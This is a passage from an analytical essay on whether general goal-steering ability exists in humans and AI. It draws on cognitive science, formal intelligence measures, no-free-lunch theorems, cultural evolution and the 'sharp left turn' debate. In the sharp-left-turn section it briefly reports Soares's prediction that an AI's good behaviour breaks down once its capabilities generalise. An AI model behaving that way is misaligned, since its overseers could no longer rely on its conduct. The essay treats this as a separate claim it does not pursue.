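- backward chaining, or reasoning from the target to what it requires, such as noticing that 32 is 4 × 8 and so the other numbers must make 8.

Two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, received the same reinforcement learning on the puzzle. Both began with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Qwen showed more of the four habits before training, and it verified and backtracked more as its score rose.

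To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on worked examples that contained them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the same habits. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholder text didn't help, and Llama stayed at about 30 to 35%. So the benefit came from the habits, not from correct solutions or extra length.

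The worked examples were all Countdown puzzles, so they might have taught Llama something specific to that game. The researchers therefore also selected mathematical documents from the web that displayed the habits and had another model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers. Llama trained on these texts also improved about as much as Qwen. A control version trained on mathematical texts with few signs of the habits improved much less. This shows that a model can learn the habits from general mathematical writing and use them in an arithmetic puzzle. The experiment stayed within mathematics, so it isn't evidence that the habits would transfer to medicine or diplomacy.

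The habits weren't equally useful even in Countdown. After Llama had learned all four, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful mix to depend on the task, and they leave coding, games and creative writing for future work. Training in one domain might therefore weaken a habit that a system needs in another.

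Other researchers have adopted the four habits to classify reasoning. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) uses them as a baseline for sorting models' reasoning and cites two more studies that use them. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) has a language model assign each step of another model's reasoning to one of several types of behaviour, including these four. Its instructions count a step as backtracking only if it reverses course. These definitions describe the form of a step, so a check counts as verification even if it misses the error, and a model can backtrack from an approach that was about to succeed. Finding the same habits in proofs and in legal reasoning would show that they were general in form, but we would still have to measure whether they led to better results in both.

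Domains also differ in how easily actions can be undone. In Countdown, a model can abandon a line of arithmetic and lose only a little time, but a surgeon can't undo a cut and a negotiator can't take back an insult. Someone who learns to try things freely and reverse course may have learned a bad habit for such work. Backtracking has the same general form across domains, and in mathematics models can learn the habit without learning the answers, but judging when to use it depends more on the domain.

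### Holding a goal in mind

People can sometimes state a rule they should be following, yet the rule has no apparent effect on their behaviour. The neuroscientist John Duncan calls this goal neglect. It is typical of patients with major damage to the frontal lobes, but healthy people do it too.

In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) taught 88 people two new tasks with five rules each. Each rule specified which key to press for a certain kind of display. Participants had to describe all of a task's rules correctly before starting it. Even so, in 28% of cases a participant got fewer than a quarter of a rule's trials right. In 65% of those cases, they could still state the rule correctly at the end.

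People who applied the rules well also tended to do well on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems. The correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for four more traditional tests of short-term and working memory, though the difference from the best of those four could be due to chance. The correlation stayed at 0.57 when the researchers left out rules that people had forgotten, so forgetting can't explain it. Duncan and colleagues propose that every task requires a person to build a mental control program, which brings in the right rule at each stage and keeps the other rules from interfering. If so, the ability to build such programs would help with almost any new task.

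This is better evidence of being general in practice than there is for any of the other four parts. But it comes from comparing people with one another, so it suggests that someone who is good at following new rules in one task will be good at it elsewhere. It doesn't show that practising one task makes the same person better at others, which the middle claim requires.

### One ability or several

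Executive functions are the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, studied three of them in 137 college students. Shifting is switching between tasks. Updating is replacing old information in memory with new. Inhibition is holding back an automatic response, such as reading the word "red" when the task is to name the blue ink it appears in.

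Each function had three tests. Demeyer, De Pue and colleagues (2026) recount in *Miyake Revisited* that the statistical model that best fitted the scores had three separate but correlated factors, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.63. A single factor should have fitted best if all nine tests measured one ability, and three uncorrelated factors if the functions were independent. Squaring the correlations shows that any two functions share between about 18% and 40% of their variation, so more than half is separate.

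Demeyer and colleagues gave nine similar tests to 247 young adult students, mostly women, and the same kind of model fitted best, though some measures of fit were mixed. Other attempts to replicate the result have failed. Several studies found no separate inhibition factor, because inhibition was almost identical to whatever all the tests had in common. One explanation is that what the tests have in common is the ability to keep a goal active. Someone who loses track of the instruction to name the ink will read the word instead. *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* describes this proposal and adds that people may also have to notice when a goal becomes relevant, as when a signal means they should stop what they were about to do. If this is right, Miyake's and Duncan's results point to the same ability.

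The separate functions matter for different kinds of problem, even when the problems all involve steering toward a goal. *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* reports that in Miyake's study, shifting predicted how often people stuck with an outdated rule when sorting cards. Inhibition predicted performance on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another.

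Brain scans show a similar mixture. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (Assem, Glasser and colleagues, 2020) examined scans of 449 people doing three kinds of task. Two had harder and easier versions, one involving memory for pictures and the other reasoning about shapes. The third compared mental arithmetic with listening to stories. The more demanding condition increased activity in much the same places each time, including a core of ten regions in each half of the brain, though these regions responded somewhat more to some tasks than to others. Duncan, one of the researchers, calls this network the multiple-demand system. Damage to parts of it is associated with disorganised behaviour and lower fluid intelligence, so the activity is probably more than a side effect of effort.

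But two tasks can use the same brain regions without using the same solution. In *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025) had 32 people find either the shortest of four lines or the highest of four tones and press a button to report its position. One of two rules determined which button went with which position, and the same two rules applied to lines and tones. The researchers could tell which rule a person was using in either task from activity in the multiple-demand system, and the two tasks drew on overlapping places. However, the pattern that identified a rule in one task did not identify the same rule in the other.

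A shared office whiteboard works the same way. Every team may depend on it and suffer if someone takes it away, but what the engineers write on it doesn't help the lawyers. If the multiple-demand system is like this, a better one would improve steering in many domains, as Yudkowsky's argument requires of a better cortex, but filling it with the rules of one domain would not. However, scans of this kind average over many thousands of neurons, so they could have missed a common code at a finer scale.

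The system also sits beside more specialised regions. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) found both general and specialised regions within Broca's area, which scientists have long associated with speech. Evidence of general machinery in the brain therefore doesn't rule out a great deal of specialisation.

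Language models sometimes fail in a way that looks like goal neglect. In the dictionary task, they had the plan and the facts they needed, and could do any single step, but eventually went wrong. Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words a model could add up in a single turn and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models couldn't manage more than six. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in every 10,000 steps.

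The resemblance to people is limited. In Duncan's experiments, neglect increased with the number of rules in the instructions, even when people knew that they wouldn't need some of them. The models had only one simple rule, but they did worse as the task got longer and, for some, after their own earlier mistakes. Some models did better when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in the record. That works for a running total, where only the latest figure matters. An agent running a company for a year can't discard its history so easily, because some old facts still matter to the goal, and identifying them requires knowledge of the business.

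## What formal theory allows and rules out

A theorem could settle this dispute by showing either that no agent can be good at many unrelated tasks, or that any agent good enough at one hard task must also be good at others. Nobody has proved either. Existing theorems do show that a fully general planner makes sense as an idea, and that no planner does better than chance in every conceivable world.

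### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula. An agent acts, its environment answers with an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
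- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

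Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns high rewards only in chess, and chess has a small weight. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude agent that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation and occasionally tries something at random. This agent would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

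The weights fall very quickly as complexity rises. If the shortest program for a guessing game is 20 bits long and the shortest for chess is 1,000, the guessing game counts 2^980 times as much. However small a margin is chosen, the environments above some level of complexity are together worth less than it. So an agent could come very close to the maximum without being able to do anything as complicated as running a company.

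### A planner for every computable world

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines in a single line of mathematics. In words, it works like this:

1. List every program that could be producing the observations and rewards.
2. Discard the programs that conflict with what has happened so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length.
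4. For every possible plan, including plans that depend on later observations, work out the average total reward under those weights.
5. Take the first action of the best plan, see what happens, and return to step 2.

None of these steps refers to chess, surgery or any other domain. Given enough experience, the same five steps would apply in every domain, so steering that isn't tied to a domain is logically possible.

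No computer could run AIXI, however. Step 2 requires knowing what every program will output, but some programs run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can identify all of them. Even without that obstacle, the search through plans would be far too large. Researchers have built rough approximations, and Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. That is evidence that the method is general, but not that skill at one game carried over to another.

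AIXI is weak evidence about brains and neural networks because its generality comes from checking every possible program, which nothing with limited time and memory can do. Hernández-Orallo (2018) points out in *I.G.* that an animal or machine with limited resources has to concentrate them on some problems at the expense of others. Specialisation may result from these limits, which AIXI doesn't have.

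Later work also weakened the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent. A program's length depends on the programming language or, more precisely, the reference machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect can be arbitrarily large. They constructed a machine on which AIXI starts out nearly certain that departing from some fixed routine will bring zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields tolerable rewards, AIXI never departs from it and so never learns that the belief is false. With a suitable choice of machine, AIXI scores close to the minimum, and any computable agent, including Deep Blue, can score close to the maximum.

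These machines are contrived, and a more natural one might give sensible rankings. But Leike and Hutter know of no agreed definition of a natural machine. Even a planner with unlimited computing power needs starting assumptions that suit its world.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem concerns the search for good values of an unknown function when the only way to learn about the function is to try points one at a time. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the original version in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give a formal statement that can be put in words as follows. The theorem covers every function that assigns a value from a finite set to each point in another finite set. For any two search methods *a* and *b* that never try the same point twice, any number of tries, any way of scoring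 the values found, and any score *k*, method *a* gets the score *k* on exactly as many of these functions as method *b* does. This looks at first like a proof that general ability is impossible.

The smallest interesting case has two points, A and B, and two possible values, 0 and 1, which makes four functions. With only two points, a method can only choose which to try first. The last two columns list the values in the order each method finds them.

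| Function | Value at A | Value at B | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both columns contain the same four results in a different order, so any way of scoring the results gives both methods the same average. If the aim is to find a 1, each method succeeds on the first try for two of the four functions and within two tries for three. Choosing at random does equally well.

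This is because, when every function is equally likely, the values already seen give no information about the rest. Someone who finds a 1 at A has narrowed the possibilities to functions 3 and 4, but the value at B is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The same is true with a million points.

In such a world, specialists would do no better than generalists. A surgeon's thousand past operations would not help with the next one. So anyone who uses the theorem to argue against general ability must also deny that people learn from practice in a single trade.

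Igel and Toussaint also worked out when the result holds if some functions are more likely than others. All methods are equal on average if and only if any two functions that contain the same values in a different arrangement are equally likely. In the table, this means functions 2 and 3 must be equally likely. If function 3 instead has a probability of 40%, function 2 has 10%, and the other two have 25% each, trying A first finds a 1 immediately 65% of the time, compared with 35% for trying B first.

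Real tasks are very unlikely to meet the condition. A hiker looking for a summit in fog can walk uphill because neighbouring points have similar heights. If all arrangements of heights were equally likely, a point at sea level would be as likely to border the summit as a point almost as high. Igel and Toussaint prove that even a modest limit on steepness breaks the condition. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure of universal intelligence, because the measure doesn't give all environments equal weight. They were replying to critics who thought the theorem ruled out universal intelligence.

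This reply removes an objection to general ability but isn't an argument for it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns that showing that real problems are unevenly distributed does not establish which method to use. How well a method performs depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on. If functions 2 and 3 swapped probabilities, the distribution would be just as uneven, but trying B first would be better.

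Wolpert's example suggests that some assumptions may hold across a very wide range of domains. In it, one scientist chooses the theory that best predicts data not used to build it, while another chooses the theory that predicts such data worst. The two do equally well when averaged over all possible worlds, but no real scientist would choose theories the second way. Researchers in every field assume that a method that has predicted well will keep doing so, and this assumption seems to serve them all. This leaves open how much of a physicist's or a lawyer's success comes from such broad assumptions, and how much from regularities found only in physics or law.

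A stronger theorem might still favour specialists. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* imagines three minds that take equal effort to build, with social, spatial and scientific abilities of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5). If a mind's power is the product of its three numbers, the minds score 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided mind is the most powerful. The numbers are invented, so a critic would still need to show that breadth takes a lot of effort to build. Legg and Hutter thought that some theorem might limit how general a computable agent can be, but they knew of none.

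### Counting skills and measuring learning

Chollet also turns his definition of intelligence, efficiency in acquiring skills, into a formula that covers a chosen range of tasks. Leaving out some weights, the score for each task is roughly

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the situations the system encountered while learning. Priors are the information it had about the task at the start, and experience is the information it received while learning.

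Suppose two systems reach the same level at a new card game. In made-up units, the generalisation difficulty is 6 and both began with priors of 2, but the first needed 10 units of experience and the second only 1. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the first a score of 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5 and the second 6 ÷ 3 = 2. A list of skills would show no difference between them, and could even wrongly rank the first higher if it had also been trained at length in ten other games.

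That makes Chollet's measure better than a list of skills for distinguishing a fast learner from a collection of separately trained abilities. It is less suited to testing the middle claim. If training in logic helped a system learn contract law, the useful parts of logic would count among the system's priors for law and lower its score. A test of transfer has to give credit instead for whatever the earlier training contributed.

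### Even and uneven profiles

Hernández-Orallo asks how evenly an agent's abilities are spread. He describes two agents with these results on five tasks:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| b | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Agent a seems more general than agent b, although their averages are equal. One could measure this by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which is 0.002 for a and 0.16 for b. But if task 3 were far harder than the rest, failing it would not suggest that b is narrow. Hernández-Orallo therefore calls an agent general if it succeeds at all tasks up to some level of difficulty and fails only at harder ones.

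Let p(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent can do. The agent's capability C is the area under the curve p(h). Its spread is √(2M − C²), where M is the area under h × p(h), and its generality is 1 divided by the spread. An agent that can do every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond has C = 10 and M = 50, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. An agent that can do half the tasks at each difficulty up to 20 and none beyond also has C = 10, but M = 100, so its spread is 10 and its generality is 0.1.

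Generality in this sense is separate from power, since an agent that could do every trivial task and nothing else would also be perfectly general. It also depends on whose abilities are used to judge difficulty, since long multiplication is hard for people and easy for a calculator. The same problem affects any index of jaggedness, which measures how uneven a system's abilities are compared with a typical person's.

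An even profile also doesn't show what caused it. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, see this as an advantage. They define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks, so they can compare AI models without assuming that any single trait called intelligence explains the scores. For the dispute about steering, not knowing the cause is a limitation, because a company could produce an even profile by training a system separately on every task.

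### Beliefs, goals and breadth

Yudkowsky and Soares support their division between prediction and steering with a theorem about choices between gambles, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Suppose someone can rank any two gambles, and the rankings never go round in a circle and meet two further consistency conditions. Then one can assign each outcome a number, called a utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

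Say that Ana likes tea best, then coffee, then water, and is indifferent between a certain coffee and a gamble with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water. If tea has a utility of 1 and water 0, coffee must have 0.7. At a café that may have run out of tea and would then bring her water, she should ask for tea only if she thinks the chance of getting it is above 70%. News about the café's supplies can change her order without changing any of the utilities. Her beliefs and her goals are separate inputs to the choice. (Strictly, the theorem takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices.)

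The If Anyone Builds It companion uses Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes to illustrate what happens when the two get mixed up. The fox jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and decides they must be sour. If it later refuses to pay a rabbit a small amount to fetch them, it has either wasted energy jumping or given up grapes it wanted.

The theorem doesn't require an agent to be competent in more than one domain. The outcomes can be three drinks, or a win, a draw and a loss at chess, so a program that can only play chess could satisfy every condition. The theorem doesn't require accurate beliefs either, since Ana could choose with perfect consistency and be wrong about every café in town. So it supports the distinction between an agent's goals and its skill at achieving them, but gives no reason to expect skill in one domain to come with skill in another.

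### What the mathematics leaves open

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that generality has no mature formal theory. In the *If Anyone Builds It* companion, they explain that they can't turn "a wider range of environments" into a formal definition because they don't know how to quantify environments and challenges. They call this unsatisfying and wish people understood general intelligence better before trying to build it.

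The formal measures all require someone to choose which tasks count and how much. Legg and Hutter's measure does this with a reference machine, Chollet's with a range of tasks, Hernández-Orallo's with a scale of difficulty, and Dhar and colleagues' with a distribution. An agent can be general under one choice and narrow under another, and no theorem determines which choice matches the world.

It would help much more to know how much exploitable structure real tasks share, beyond the few assumptions that every science makes, and whether training finds it. Suppose that planning a chemical synthesis and planning a lawsuit share a deep pattern. AIXI would find the pattern if it helped, because it tries every program. A neural network with limited data might learn a separate set of rules for each task, as Alice did with her routes.

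## From foraging to rocketry: the evolution analogy

A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea. In vehicles of their own design, people have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale. Yudkowsky and Soares use this comparison in the If Anyone Builds It companion as evidence that selection made humans good at solving problems in general. In steps, the argument goes like this:

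1. Natural selection shaped human brains by favouring ancestors who did well at foraging and social life, in which the hardest engineering problem was something like making a spear.
2. People with much the same brains later built skyscrapers, submarines and moon rockets.
3. Genes can't have encoded these skills, because no ancient ancestor had more or fewer children through being good or bad at rocketry.
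4. So selection for one set of tasks produced an ability to steer outcomes in many others.
5. Training a neural network is also a process of optimisation, so it too may produce abilities far beyond the tasks it rewards.

Steps 2 and 3 are hard to dispute. Spaceflight is less than a century old, and selection needs far more than a few generations to build anything complicated. Soares remarks in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that humanity reached the Moon without first "killing off the least-successful rocket engineers" for many generations.

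Step 1 is less simple than it looks, because foraging isn't a single task. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) propose that teaching, accurate copying and innovation evolved as adaptations to a foraging way of life in which people divided up the work, cooperated with unrelated companions and often moved between camps. If so, selection directly favoured learning new things from other people. The closest AI equivalent would be a system that was trained on a wide variety of tasks, including learning from others, and then did well on still more. Its success would be poor evidence about how well a system trained only to prove theorems would do at other tasks.

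### Culture

No one could have planned a moon landing from scratch. Wernher von Braun, who led the development of NASA's largest rocket, had already spent years building rockets for Nazi Germany. Someone with the same brain in 1500 would have made no progress toward a moon landing.

Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and other researchers on cultural evolution think human success comes mainly from accumulated knowledge. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* describes how a population with fairly modest intelligence could keep inventing practices and choosing among them until, after enough generations, the results are more sophisticated than anything a lone genius could invent. Even simple objects such as the paper clip and the dinner fork went through a series of worse versions.

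Henrich's example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Thorough soaking and toasting make it edible. But even amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years. A cook who relied on her own judgment might skip a tedious step, notice nothing wrong and slowly poison her family. She does better to follow the recipe, even if she doesn't know why it works.

Culture may even explain why the human brain more than tripled in size over the last few million years. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models how this could have happened. On this account, step 4 credits the wrong thing, because selection gave people an ability to absorb and pass on knowledge, and most of their skill in any particular domain comes from that knowledge.

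In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested a version of this idea against the view that humans simply have more general intelligence than apes. They gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger. The other six were social, such as copying a solution after a demonstration. If humans just had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same margin on both kinds of task.

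| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, average** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social, average** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, but about twice as well on the social ones. However, about two-thirds of that lead comes from social learning, a single task with three trials. Without it, the children would average about 69% on the social tasks and the chimpanzees about 49%.

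Herrmann and colleagues also mention the possibility that the special human ability is understanding hidden causes in general, including the thoughts that cause other people's behaviour. The children beat the chimpanzees at three of the four causality tasks, including using a noise to work out where a reward was (85% to 61%). The chimpanzees did better only at the fourth, using a stick to reach a reward (74% to 23%). A general ability to understand hidden causes would be much closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind, since engineers also need it.

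The equal physical scores also come from comparing toddlers with chimpanzees whose average age was ten. The researchers chose young children to avoid the effects of schooling, so the tests would have missed any general ability that develops later. Testing older children wouldn't settle the question either, because they would have learned much more from other people.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the children and apes also differed in their surroundings, their relevant experience, and how the researchers recruited and tested them. For example, the children had spent their lives among people who point at things. In an earlier experiment on pointing, two apes raised by humans did about as well as the children. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their apes had grown up in close contact with human carers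 and were bolder than the children around new people and objects. But growing up near people isn't the same as growing up in a family. If the objection is right, the study is weaker evidence for a special human social skill, but it still isn't evidence for general intelligence.

### What it takes to accumulate culture

Someone who believes in a general ability can accept all of this about culture and ask why only humans have so much of it. Some apes also pass on habits, but no ape tradition has led to anything like metalworking. Perhaps a species needs a general ability to reason before its culture can accumulate.

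Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, ran a computer experiment in which people and simple learning programs produced virtual artefacts. Human reasoning played an important part in the innovations, but so did culture. Groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time, and they did best when information was easy to get and the population was large and only partly connected. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* compares three versions of another laboratory experiment on how technology improves, and similarly argues that learning from others is inseparable from reasoning about causes.

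Selection for learning from others might also improve the ability to solve problems alone. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, found that Sumatran orangutans in zoos solved problems better than Bornean ones, which are less sociable in the wild. The Sumatran orangutans were also more cautious and better at restraining themselves. But with only two species, some other difference between them could be responsible. Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates, and fossil hominins*, reviews evidence that differences in innovation, tool use and social learning across birds and primates are all associated with the size of certain brain areas, and suggests that a single domain-general intelligence may be behind all three.

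New Caledonian crows show that reasoning well about one kind of cause doesn't guarantee reasoning well about others. They use tools in complex ways and are good at reasoning about causes, but according to *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition*, they don't understand that another crow can serve as a "social tool". Evolution can therefore produce sophisticated technical reasoning that doesn't extend to social problems, though this doesn't show that human reasoning has the same limit.

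The general ability might come from culture. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* contrasts Boyd, who emphasises blind imitation over intelligence, with Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist who thinks people inherit many of their ways of thinking through culture. If Heyes is right, children learn some of their general thinking skills from the people around them, much as they learn to read. A language model might then learn the same skills from human writing. But in that case the evidence for general skills would come from what people learn, and selection for foraging would explain much less of these skills.

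### Choosing the examples

The moon landing is a hand-picked example. People talk about the unfamiliar things they succeeded at, but seldom about those they never managed or never thought to try. A fairer test would list the domains first and then count the successes.

Examples of reuse have another problem, which also affected Yudkowsky's point that humans have no car-design cortex. Any skill that evolution didn't supply has to reuse other abilities, whether those are very general or a patchwork of specialized ones, so reuse alone isn't evidence for either view.

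The better evidence is how much people achieve by reusing old abilities. Chimpanzees also face new problems with old abilities, but they don't prove theorems. The falcon and the whale are also useful examples, because they weren't chosen from a list of human specialities. Soares similarly points out that people with machines easily outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and the weight they can carry.

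One could extend this test by asking whether people with tools can outdo each species at what it does best. People would win many of these contests, but nobody has built a machine that feeds, repairs and reproduces itself as an ant colony does. A person without tools would lose to both the falcon and the whale, so even a fair list wouldn't separate the brain's contribution from culture's.

### What genes can pass on

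Ngo points out that genes transmit very little knowledge, so each child has to relearn the world. This is a specific reason to doubt that training will repeat what evolution did. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, or about 750 megabytes, while an adult brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. Genes can't specify the strength of each connection, so selection can improve most skills only by improving how people learn.

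Training adjusts a neural network's connections directly, and every copy of the finished network keeps those adjustments. A developer can therefore add a million facts about chemistry without making the network any better at learning law.

John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, disagreed with Ngo for two reasons. The first was that most of the genome is junk, so space in it can't be scarce. If passing on more knowledge through genes had been useful, it would already have evolved. Someone replied that useful DNA, unlike junk, needs maintenance, because mutations keep damaging it and selection has to keep removing the damage. Wentworth conceded that he hadn't considered this, but he thought it wasn't a bottleneck because the maintenance each gene needs doesn't increase with the number of genes.

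Much of Ngo's argument might hold even if the genome had unlimited space. The location of a waterhole matters to one group for perhaps a few generations, which is too few people and too short a time for selection to encode it in the genome. People would still have to learn facts like this.

Wentworth's other reason was that both evolution and the training of large networks tend to compress what they learn, with or without a bottleneck. For example, a network with ten on-off switches might have one solution that works whenever three particular switches are set correctly and another that requires eight. The remaining switches can be in any position, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to have the first solution and only 2² = 4 ways to have the second. A search is much more likely to find the first. If general solutions usually need fewer settings, training will tend to find them.

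Wentworth offered this as a quick sketch. Whether general solutions need fewer settings depends on the tasks. Beth's map takes less memory than Alice's routes only when there are many places to go. So the argument gives some reason to expect general machinery from varied training, but much less reason to expect it from training on a narrow task.

### The sharp left turn

Soares predicts that an AI system will at some point start to work well far outside its training and master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and compares it to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He also expects the system's good behaviour to break down at the same time, but that is a separate claim about its goals.

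He expects such a broad leap because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He thinks these lessons share a simple logical structure, just as the laws of arithmetic underlie many facts about sharing apples. Many different starting points should therefore lead to general competence. He mentions the objection that humans pulled ahead only because they invented culture, but declines to dispute it.

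In a comment, Ngo asked why a common structure should mean that scientific skill and the coherent pursuit of goals arrive at about the same time. He used an analogy from physics. Matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, so someone before the industrial revolution might have predicted that people would soon make matter in enormous quantities. They would have been wrong, because making one kilogram takes about 25 billion kilowatt-hours of energy. Similarly, two skills could share a deep structure and still require very different amounts of training.

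In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope takes up the objection about culture that Soares left aside. He first compares the speed of learning with the speed of evolution. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. In other animals, according to Pope, death wipes out all of this learning. But if humans pass on just one part in 10,000, their culture will advance roughly 100,000 times faster than their genes. Human abilities could therefore increase rapidly once culture began to accumulate, even though individual brains were improving only gradually.

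Pope sees no similar opportunity in AI, because developers put most of their computing power into training one large model on data that already contains a great deal of human culture, rather than training millions of small models and throwing away what they learned. He also thinks people became good at so many things because each generation left the next a wider range of material to learn from, partly through science. He therefore sees no reason, based on human evolution, to expect a sudden jump in an AI's generality unless its training data also becomes broader. Pope does think AI could improve quickly in other ways, for example by doing AI research.

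He goes further, saying that once we understand why human capabilities grew so quickly, we shouldn't use evolution at all to forecast AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons. That seems right. Pope's explanation weakens the case for a sudden leap, but human history is still evidence about how many different things one kind of brain can learn. Pope also overstates the contrast with other animals, because some apes do pass on what they learn. If animals were already doing this before humans existed, we still need to explain why humans pass on so much more.

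Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, argues that culture depends on people selecting the better ideas and building on them, as well as passing them on. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data. They could do this because they can tell whether an idea makes sense. Byrnes thinks people can use the same judgment in any field, including law and military strategy, where no computer program can check the answer.

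If Byrnes is right, Pope's explanation leaves out the ability that most resembles general skill at steering outcomes. Byrnes concedes that there is some truth in the objection that fields without clear tests make little progress. If judgment works well only where mistakes quickly become clear, it is less general than he suggests.

In January 2025 Byrnes thought publicly available AI models still largely lacked this combination of abilities. A model could detect a mistake during a conversation but couldn't remove the error from what it had permanently learned. He expected future systems to develop the full combination in every field, probably over more than one training run. On his account, AI could therefore become much more general without a matching increase in human-made training data, which is his clearest disagreement with Pope.

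### From selection to training

Evolution and training also produce different things. Evolution produced a genome, which builds a brain that spends decades learning. Byrnes compares the genome to the code that programmers write for a machine-learning system, and a person's lifetime of learning to the system's training. In this comparison, evolution is like a search for good settings in the code.

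On this comparison, a rocket engineer has trained on rocketry, and the moon landing shows that one learning method can produce many skills given the right training. Pope similarly says that modern people are a new training run of much the same system, rather than ancient foragers put to work in a new environment. But Step 5 requires that a network trained on one set of tasks will be good at others without much new training. The human example would support this only if a person's skill in one field also helped in distant ones, which we can't infer from different people having mastered different fields.

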